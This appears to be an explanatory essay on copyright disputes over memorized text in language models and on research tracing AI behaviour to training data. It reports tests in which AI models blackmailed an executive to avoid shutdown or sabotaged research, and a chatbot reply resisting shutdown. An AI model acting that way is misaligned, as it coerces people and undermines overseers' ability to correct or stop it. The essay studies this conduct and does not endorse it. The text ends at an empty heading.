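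Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 conversations in every million contain a prompt that could elicit the passage, the model recites it in 12 percent of those, and a filter blocks 90 percent of the recitations. The passage would then reach users in 1.2 conversations per million (100 × 0.12 × 0.1), which is the rate OpenAI reported. Someone who sent only such prompts and got around the filter would get the passage from the same model 12 percent of the time.

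OpenAI describes removing duplicates from training data, adjusting the training procedure, teaching models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and screening their output. The screening uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can quickly check whether a piece of text is probably on a list. The full training data would be too large to check against, so OpenAI ran tests to find sequences that its models were especially likely to regurgitate and put those on the list. An internal project called Giraffe did some of this work. The rate of 1.2 per million therefore partly measures how well OpenAI blocks text it knows its models can produce.

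The expert studies in the news cases show the same gap. OpenAI's expert asked questions about a random sample of 710 articles and found no verbatim text in more than 68,000 outputs. When he tried to force regurgitation of 19 articles with over 9,400 prompts, he recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their content. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, and some of the models they tested were not public. According to OpenAI, they recovered partial text from under 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those works.

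PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the plaintiffs assert rights in more than 10.8 million works. If the 2.6 percent is a share of nearly all of them, it could amount to roughly a quarter of a million articles. The 4.4 percent figure is an average, so it also doesn't show how high the worst cases are.

The two kinds of measurement bear on different legal questions. If ChatGPT gives a user a long passage from an article, the question is whether that output infringes, and the rate in use indicates how often this happens and how much it might hurt the publisher. Whether the model itself is a copy depends on what can be reproduced from it, so the extraction results are the relevant evidence. OpenAI offers its figure of 24 instances mainly to answer the charge that ChatGPT regurgitates articles, which is a proper use of it. The figure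 would mislead only if someone cited it to show that the weights contain no articles.

OpenAI may be able to win on fair use without winning the second question. Its main precedent is *Google Books*, in which Google scanned millions of books to build a search tool. Google made complete copies, but the appeals court still found fair use because users could see only snippets. OpenAI points out that the plaintiffs' experts in that case extracted 16 percent of a book, far more than the 4.4 percent here. That comparison could persuade the court even if the model contains copies.

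### Piano rolls, MP3s and Lemley's doubt

The usual reply to the claim that models contain "only statistical parameters" is that a compressed file is still a copy. An MP3 contains numbers from which a player computes an approximation of the recording. Compression permanently removes part of the recording, but people still consider an MP3 of a song a copy of it.

In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that perforated player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, because people could not read them. News/Media Alliance (2023), a publishers' trade group, cited that ruling in its comments to the Copyright Office and noted that Congress reversed the result the following year. The current Copyright Act covers works that people can perceive only "with the aid of a machine or device". That weakens any argument that a model's weights cannot be a copy because people cannot read them.

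But the comparison with MP3s has limits. An MP3 player plays the same song every time without a prompt, while a language model usually needs some of the text as a prompt and may diverge from the original after a few sentences. The comparison also depends on the book. Llama 3.1 70B behaves much like an MP3 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but not of most other books that researchers have tested on it.

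Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told The Atlantic that even in the strong cases he is not sure whether the model "contains" the book or amounts to "a set of instructions" for producing a copy on request. Lemley has represented Meta and Stability AI in copyright suits, but he also co-wrote the study that extracted the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama. His doubt is about how to describe the weights legally, not about what the model outputs.

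An MP3 is also a set of instructions for making sound, so his distinction would not automatically clear the companies. It matters more for deciding who makes the copy. A company can argue that the user made it if the copy exists only once someone sends a prompt, but not if it is already in the weights, because then the company made it during training, before there were any users.

### Munich and London

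On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court became the first major court to rule that memorized text in a language model's weights is a copy. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts.

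The court rejected both arguments. It concluded that the model contained the lyrics, because they were too long for the matches to be coincidence. EU law covers reproduction "in any form", and the court held that it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across the weights. It compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files. It also found that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover memorization, and held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple. When the court issued the judgment, OpenAI could still appeal.

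*Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026 and ordered it to pay damages. According to a law firm's summary quoted in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found a reproduction "through memorisation in the model", and this time it considered academic research on extraction. The second ruling makes the court's position clearer but adds less authority than agreement from a different court would.

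A week before the GEMA decision against OpenAI, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

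The Munich court's ruling in the Suno case does not contradict the English ruling as directly as The Freelance writes, because the two courts had different evidence and arguments before them. GEMA showed the Munich judges lyrics that the model had produced. Getty argued that the model's weights counted as an infringing copy because making them had involved copying, and it did not try to prove that they contained its pictures. The High Court therefore did not have to decide what happens when a claimant shows that a model can reproduce a particular work almost exactly. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

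### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two American judges ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, but neither decided whether a model is a copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and could recite parts of them. This did not help the plaintiffs, because they had not claimed that Claude ever gave users infringing text, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup said that a case about infringing outputs would be different.

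In *Bartz*, the judge ruled for Anthropic on training even though he assumed that Claude contained copies of the works it was trained on, which OpenAI and Google had denied about models in their comments to the Copyright Office. Plaintiffs cannot cite this assumption as a finding that Claude contains copies.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found very little evidence of memorization. He relied on expert testimony that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books, the minimum that the standard extraction test would count. The Atlantic objects that published research has since proved that testimony wrong. For example, researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to produce more than 10,000 words of "The Case for Reparations," an essay by the plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates, by starting with its first sentence. Chhabria's finding reflects the tests the two sides presented,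 and another court with better tests could reach a different finding about the same model.

No appeals court has reviewed how either judge handled memorization. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, which left no reason to appeal the issue. OpenAI cited both rulings in its September 2026 briefs and listed no appeal decision for either, though lawyers are expected to mention any that exist.

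The next American ruling on whether models store copies will probably come from Judge Stein in the OpenAI cases, where the question has so far come up mostly as an allegation. The court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in the Ziff Davis suit recounts the publisher's claim that a model can reproduce substantial portions of its training material "when provided with the right prompt", but the court was summarizing the complaint there, not making a finding. The news publishers have asked for judgment against OpenAI only on claims that it copied their articles for training. According to PPC Land, they say their claims about ChatGPT's outputs are not ready for a decision until the court rules on the request for sanctions. Stein could therefore decide whether training was fair use without deciding whether the models contain copies.

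## Safety research that traces behaviour to training text

Much of what safety researchers study falls outside the dispute over stored copies. They try to find out which training text led to a behaviour and whether adding or removing text would change it. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's explanation of why Claude blackmailed people in tests.

### The blackmail tests and three possible causes

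The tests come from a 2025 Anthropic study of sixteen models from several developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes one in which the model monitors email at a fictional company and finds that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic designed the scenario to push models toward blackmail, so these rates don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. The company says it has seen no cases there.

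Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behaviour.
2. Claude had generalized badly from other training, such as the training meant to make it more capable.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. They suggest that Claude, with no guidance for that situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it predicted an AI in such a story would.

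Their case against the other two explanations rests mainly on an experiment with a smaller model. They put four versions of it through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, and alignment improved even in the version that had received no special preparation. They conclude that neither kind of later training caused the problem. But they used only training environments that target harmlessness, which they expected to be the most likely to reduce bad behaviour. The result is some evidence against the first explanation but little evidence against the second, because the experiment left out the training that would be the cause under that explanation.

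### What Anthropic's experiments showed

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This suggests that the safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than it had shaped the model's behaviour in general. The experiment does not show where the model learned how the other characters should act.

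Another experiment tried to change the pretraining prior directly. The researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and then on a general set of chats. They trained a comparison model only on the chats. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less. The fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 percent comes from a larger experiment that mixed stories with documents about the constitution, so it cannot be attributed to the stories alone.

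The researchers also varied the safety training. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added safety training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Responses that avoid the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that avoid it and reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
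| More responses of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every training response behind the 15 percent figure showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the tests, but training on these responses barely helped. Adding the reasons for the refusal helped far more. The effect of the advice in the last row also depended on its quality. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19 percent.

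These experiments show that good stories and better safety training reduce the behaviour, but the claim that bad stories caused it is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues report no test in which they removed science fiction from the pretraining text and retrained the model. Stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce blackmail even if Claude had picked up the idea from crime novels or news reports. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

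In a sample of reasoning in the paper's appendix, the model justifies blackmail by citing the goal in its instructions, which was to serve American interests. It may have drawn on science fiction, where machines often put their mission above people, but a model that simply pursued its assigned goal too hard might write the same thing, so the sample doesn't settle where the behaviour came from either.

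### The firmer public version

Anthropic was less cautious in its announcement on X, where it said it believed that "the original source" of the blackmail was online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026). The technical post says only that Claude most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and treats the link from those expectations to blackmail as a hypothesis. The announcement also covers more than science fiction, since news stories, forum posts and safety research can all portray AI as evil.

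Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes more of the announcement, including a statement that the later training Anthropic used at the time was making the behaviour neither worse nor better. This statement is hard to reconcile with the renaming experiment, in which the model behaved better as the character Anthropic had trained.

Much of the press coverage dropped the remaining caution. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) did quote the words "most likely learned" from the technical post. Silicon Canals presented science fiction as the proven cause, then published a correction in October 2026. The corrected article adds that the pretraining data for later Claude models may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which makes their perfect scores less informative. Claude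 Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, was also trained on scenarios built to resemble the tests.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Other researchers have run the kind of removal test that Anthropic's post lacks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most writing about AI filtered out, along with negative mentions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

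The researchers then asked the models questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other.

| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
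|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly made the models choose better, which supports Anthropic's general idea but not its specific suggestion about science fiction. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, including news and research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show which kind mattered.

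The baseline is also less alarming than it looks, because the model trained on ordinary text chose the good option slightly more often than the 50 percent expected from picking at random between two actions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models were too weak to carry out anything like the blackmail scenario.

Some of the differences lasted through later safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one also trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text, which counts against the idea that such documents simply make models behave badly. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of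 a model that has seen more of it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can override the effect of earlier training text. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair-trading rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent, although the model's answers in conversation still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

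These results partly support Anthropic's explanation and partly weaken it. The 90 percent result fits the idea that a model relies on text from its earlier training when later training leaves a question open. The 13 percent result shows that a small amount of later training can reverse a behaviour. A small flaw in Claude's later training could therefore have had a large effect, and Anthropic would need stronger evidence than it published to rule that out. Baines and colleagues used an invented setting and caution that their methods may differ from those of the large companies.

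### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Data filtering, the removal of chosen kinds of text before training, has a clearer record when the target is knowledge. In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small model to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained a new model on what was left. Its score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous science fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on general tests. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because guessing alone would score 25 percent, and it counts only the part of the score above that:

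(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether an attacker could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training text. They used a list of terms related to biological threats to remove between 8 and 10 percent of the documents from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models' general abilities did not suffer. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining, but the filtered models still resisted relearning the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. They could, however, use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

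O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere, and it may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Later results from Tice and colleagues, whose team included O'Brien, partly support this. Filtering improved the models' choices, but adding good examples improved them much more. So even if evil-AI stories contributed to the blackmail, deleting them might not be the best remedy.

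### From a behaviour back to its sources

A filtering experiment tests a category of text that someone chose in advance. Training data attribution starts from the behaviour and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. The classic tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. It asks how the model's output would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

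influence of example z ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here f measures the behaviour, such as the probability the model gives a certain response. The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is how the model's error on example z changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises when the weights move. The first term, ∇f, is how the behaviour changes as each weight changes. An example scores high if training on it moves the weights so that the behaviour becomes more likely.

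For a model with billions of weights, H would be a table with billions of rows and columns. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that made the calculation possible for Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights. The behaviours it examined included a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing and learning.

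The most influential passage found for the largest model comes from a scene in which a computer named Hal talks to Dr. Chandra before a spacecraft leaves. Both are characters from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The passage looks like the kind of source that Anthropic suggested three years later, except that this Hal isn't evil. He says he enjoys working with human beings and goes on with the countdown. The next most influential passage is about a man dying of thirst in a desert and has nothing to do with AI. For a model with 810 million weights, one of the top passages was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, apparently because it shared a few words with the chatbot's reply.

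Grosse and colleagues did not claim that Clarke's novel caused the refusal. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they analysed the pretrained model even though a fine-tuned one had written the reply. They also found that influence was spread over many passages. The scores estimate the effect of a very small change to the finished model, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the text and retraining.

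Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, largely solved that last problem for smaller training runs. They give every training example a weight of 1 and fix everything that is normally random, such as the order of the examples. They then treat the entire training run as one long calculation and work backwards through it to find exactly how the behaviour responds to each example's weight. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, they add up these responses for the group and reverse the sign.

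To check the predictions, the researchers removed random 1 percent samples from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and retrained the model each time. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Older methods did no better than guessing.

This method takes a lot of computation because every behaviour needs its own pass back through the whole training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by combining many questions in each pass, with some loss of accuracy. They tested this on a language model with 92 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

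### Why the culprit is rarely one document

A high influence score does not mean that removing the text would remove the behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to about 45 percent of a set of mostly unrelated questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate only to about 40 percent, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. The scores contain information, but the most influential examples differed from one model to another.

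The examples were also interchangeable. Training on a random 5 percent of them made the model about as misaligned as training on all of them. Together the examples caused the behaviour, but removing any one of them would have changed almost nothing. If Claude did learn from science fiction, removing any one novel would probably make almost no difference either.

A whole document is sometimes the wrong unit for tracing behaviour to training text. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment on toxic language in which deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but damaged the model's general language ability. Suppressing particular words and their immediate surroundings during training worked far better, cutting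 toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a successful change to the training data does not prove that the explanation behind it was right, a caution that also applies to Anthropic's stories.

None of these methods can yet identify the particular works behind a commercial model's behaviour, but they can rank passages worth investigating. For small models, the best methods can predict quite precisely how removing a given book from the training data would change the model's behaviour, and for most books the change is likely to be very small.

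### How specific a safety claim can be

Some safety claims identify the training text behind a behaviour more precisely than others, and the more precise claims are more useful both to safety researchers and to people suing AI companies.

| What the claim identifies | Example | Use for safety | Use for a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genre | Science fiction about AI (Kutasov and colleagues) | Suggests what kind of text to add | Very little, since a genre has no owner |
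| A category of content | Text about weapons (Anthropic's filtering experiment) | Lets developers filter the text and train again | Evidence that the company can sort its training text and leave some out |
| A dataset | DCLM, a public collection of web text (O'Brien and colleagues) | Lets outsiders repeat the test and check other models trained on it | Evidence of where the company got its copies |
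| A named work | A scene with Clarke's characters (Grosse and colleagues) | Lets readers judge whether the attribution makes sense | An identifiable owner, and evidence that the company copied the text |

A claim about a genre is too vague to test. To run their experiment, Tice and colleagues had to decide which documents counted as writing about AI, and another team could reasonably choose differently. O'Brien and colleagues complain that the large developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, other developers can't copy a filter that works or avoid one that fails. Naming the dataset also matters because several companies may have trained on it, so a problem in one model may exist in others.

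To check an attribution method, safety researchers need to see the passages it picks out, though they seldom need a book's title to fix a model. A reader who saw only the scores for the 810-million-parameter model would not know that the method had picked out a text about bishops.

Each step increases the legal risk because it supplies something a copyright claim needs. Tracing behaviour to a category of text shows that the company can tell what is in its training text. That makes it harder for the company to argue that it could not have left out certain works. It could also help a plaintiff argue that the infringement was wilful, meaning knowing or reckless, which raises the maximum damages a US court can award. Identifying a dataset can reveal that the copies came from a pirate library, as with Books3. If a specific work is named, its author learns that the company used her text, and perhaps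 that it affected the product. None of this shows that the model memorized the work, and whether it weakens a fair use defence is a separate question.

A company facing lawsuits therefore has a reason to say "science fiction" without naming particular books. But Anthropic's experiments did not identify any particular books, and current methods probably could not have done so for a model of Claude's size, so its vagueness is not evidence that it knows more than it published.

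## The transformative use defence

If Claude did learn from science fiction how a threatened AI behaves, a science fiction writer might hope this makes it harder for a company to justify copying her books. That depends on what the companies claim about learning in their main copyright defence.

### The argument in three steps

In its September 2026 brief against the Authors Guild and a group of novelists, OpenAI (2026) argues roughly as follows:

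1. OpenAI copied books to derive patterns from them: rules of language, general concepts and facts about the world. Copyright protects none of these.
2. The authors wrote their books for people to read and enjoy, so training has a different purpose.
3. ChatGPT does not normally give users the text of the books, so it does not replace them.

If all three claims are true, training is transformative. That favours OpenAI on the first fair use factor and leaves little market harm to weigh under the fourth.

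The argument predates chatbots, and American courts have found fair use where companies copied whole works to build search engines, a plagiarism detector and compatible video games. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has written about such cases since 2009 and calls the principle "non-expressive use". Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that copying that never communicates the author's expression to a new audience does not replace the original, and is fair unless it significantly harms the market in some other way.

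OpenAI supports the first two steps with evidence of its aims. It cites its own research papers from years before the lawsuit that describe goals such as capturing "longer-range linguistic structure". It also points out that it judges pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has never seen, a test that rewards learning general patterns rather than memorizing passages. The third step is a claim about the product, so extraction experiments and records of real conversations can provide evidence against it.

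### Two rulings for the companies

Two federal judges in California accepted most of this argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup called training on books "spectacularly" transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria saw "no serious question" that Meta's use of the books was highly transformative. Both also refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, reasoning that copyright does not entitle an author to control the market for that use.

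Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether competition from new machine-written books counts against fair use. Language models let people produce novels in enormous numbers, and these may take sales from existing novels without copying a sentence of them. Lawyers call this market dilution. Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well leads to competing books, and held that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria thought dilution could defeat fair use in many cases, because someone who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one is still substituting one for the other, if indirectly. He ruled for Meta anyway because the plaintiffs had not presented enough evidence of this harm, so his remarks on dilution did not decide the case.

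They also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from the pirate site Library Genesis as a step in training, and therefore as fair. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated copies, which it kept in a general-purpose library, as a separate use. He held that building this library was not fair use, regardless of what Anthropic later did with some of the books.

That ruling exposed Anthropic to damages before it settled for $1.5 billion. The Epoch Times' *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Infringement* (2025) puts the number of works at around 500,000, or about $3,000 per work. The settlement resolved a claim about pirated copies, so it does not show what training on lawfully bought books would cost. Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic could train on those without paying more than the purchase price.

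### The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*

The first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The developer, Ross Intelligence, was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and has since closed. Ross trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries, written by Westlaw's editors, of the points of law in a court opinion.

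On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

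According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case. Thomson Reuters had asked the court not to go further, and the company's brief made the same point in almost the same words, as Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* notes. Users of Ross's tool were meant to type in a legal question and get back quotations from judicial opinions, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The tool selected existing text rather than generating new text, and it did much the same job as Westlaw.

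Ross lost at the second step of the argument because its purpose was not different enough. A company with a truly different purpose can still use the defence, but the ruling helps any plaintiff who can show that a developer set out to build a competitor. Madigan (2026) reads it that way in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance complains in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did "a disservice to fair use". The two groups have filed on opposite sides in New York, where the Third Circuit's decision is persuasive but not binding.

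### The motions before Judge Stein

In the New York cases, both sides asked Judge Stein on 4 September 2026 for summary judgment, which a judge can grant only if no important fact is in real dispute. Hendrix wrote on 11 November that the decision was still pending.

Microsoft (2026) calls training on books "profoundly transformative". The novelists respond in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), which also quotes OpenAI's presentation about models that "want to regurgitate". Their arguments are allegations unless Judge Stein accepts them.

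One argument against the defence is that OpenAI built its models partly to replace authors. Much of the evidence is under seal, but some is public and embarrassing. In 2022 OpenAI hired Tarun Gogineni to lead its work on writing quality. In 2025, while George R. R. Martin was suing the company, Gogineni wrote in a post that getting a GPT model to finish Martin's series *A Song of Ice and Fire* was his "research mission". OpenAI's purpose matters because Judge Chhabria, who found no sign that Meta had developed Llama to produce competing books, added in a footnote that the first fair use factor would favour authors if a model were designed for that. One employee's post is weak evidence of why OpenAI trained GPT-3 several years earlier, though it is better evidence of what the company's writing team was doing later. OpenAI says it was trying to model language in general.

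The authors' argument about justification may be more dangerous for OpenAI. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a magazine illustration that Warhol had based on a photographer's portrait of Prince. The authors read that decision to mean that a copier needs a reason for using that particular work. They say experts for OpenAI and Microsoft admit that a general-purpose model doesn't need the authors' books. The news publishers say the same about their articles, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

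The authors also cite a 2001 ruling by Stein himself, about a BBC broadcast on Irish politics that included a copyrighted song. He said that "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would count against the BBC. OpenAI replies that training takes hundreds of billions of words or more, and quotes Alsup's view that if a company needs so many works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using the next. That is a good answer to a single novelist, but a weaker one to a class action on behalf of authors generally, who can ask why the text had to include copyrighted books at all.

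The two sides rely on different evidence about market harm. OpenAI's economist compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with those of books OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference. The plaintiffs cite a study that found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books as a category. Both findings could be correct. The named plaintiffs include John Grisham and Jodi Picoult, and Chhabria himself doubted that machine-written books would draw many readers away from famous authors. Unknown writers probably have more to fear, but OpenAI's economist did not study their sales.

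Even solid evidence of dilution would matter only if copyright law counts dilution as harm. OpenAI says it doesn't, because a new book that copies no protected expression is lawful competition, no matter how many such books there are. The authors say the comparison with human writers fails because a model can produce endless books at almost no cost. More sales figures won't settle this dispute, because it is about what copyright is for.

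A similar dispute concerns licences. The authors count more than 120 public agreements between AI companies and content providers. They rely on a 1994 ruling against Texaco, which had photocopied journal articles although a licensing system existed. OpenAI calls the argument circular, because anyone making fair use could have paid for permission instead.

On 1 September the US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI, although the government is not a party to the case. The Intercept, one of the plaintiffs, published the statement as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The department argues that a ruling against training would weaken national security and leave the field to the few companies able to pay licence fees, while handing "large subsidies" to "old mainstream media companies". It also suggests that if dilution counted, Joan Didion, who as a teenager copied Hemingway's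 stories on a typewriter to study his sentences, would have had to pay him for everything she published. The statement, which Stein does not have to follow, covers only the training stage and takes no position on whether licensing at this scale is feasible.

Most of the 56 outside briefs come from groups with a predictable side. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative and that even transformative training would not automatically be fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association support OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Wikimedia thinks the training was probably fair but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. OpenAI published excerpts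 from 20 briefs that favour its position, including Sag's, which formally supports neither party, but not Wikimedia's.

### Why a lesson learned from stories fits the defence

Copyright does not protect ideas, including the idea of a machine that resists being switched off. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court that covers New York, observed that anyone can summarise a play in more and more general terms, and that at some point the summary becomes too general to be protected. He added that nobody had ever been able to fix where that boundary lies, but "AIs in stories try to survive" is general enough to be unprotected wherever it is.

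OpenAI lists "general concepts" among the things a model learns. An expectation about how AIs behave is a general concept, so Anthropic's account of the blackmail describes an example of what OpenAI says training does. OpenAI also relies on the appeals court in *Google Books*, which saw no copyright problem in a service that extracts "thematic markers" from books.

Identifying the novel that caused a behaviour would not change this. To prove that an output infringes, an author has to show that the company copied her work and that the output is substantially similar to her protected expression. Training data attribution could help prove copying but not similarity. Even if the scene with Arthur C. Clarke's computer Hal that Grosse and colleagues found did cause the chatbot's objection to being shut down, the reply would contain nothing of Clarke's that copyright protects, because it shares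 an attitude with Hal and not his lines. Attribution also adds little to proof of copying when a company already concedes it. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained on at least one of the plaintiffs' books.

OpenAI's lawyers tell the court that the company trains its models "to minimize potential bias from its training data". This is close to a safety finding, because a bias picked up from text is a kind of learned behaviour. The lawyers present the effort to remove it as a point in OpenAI's favour.

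### Where safety research could still hurt

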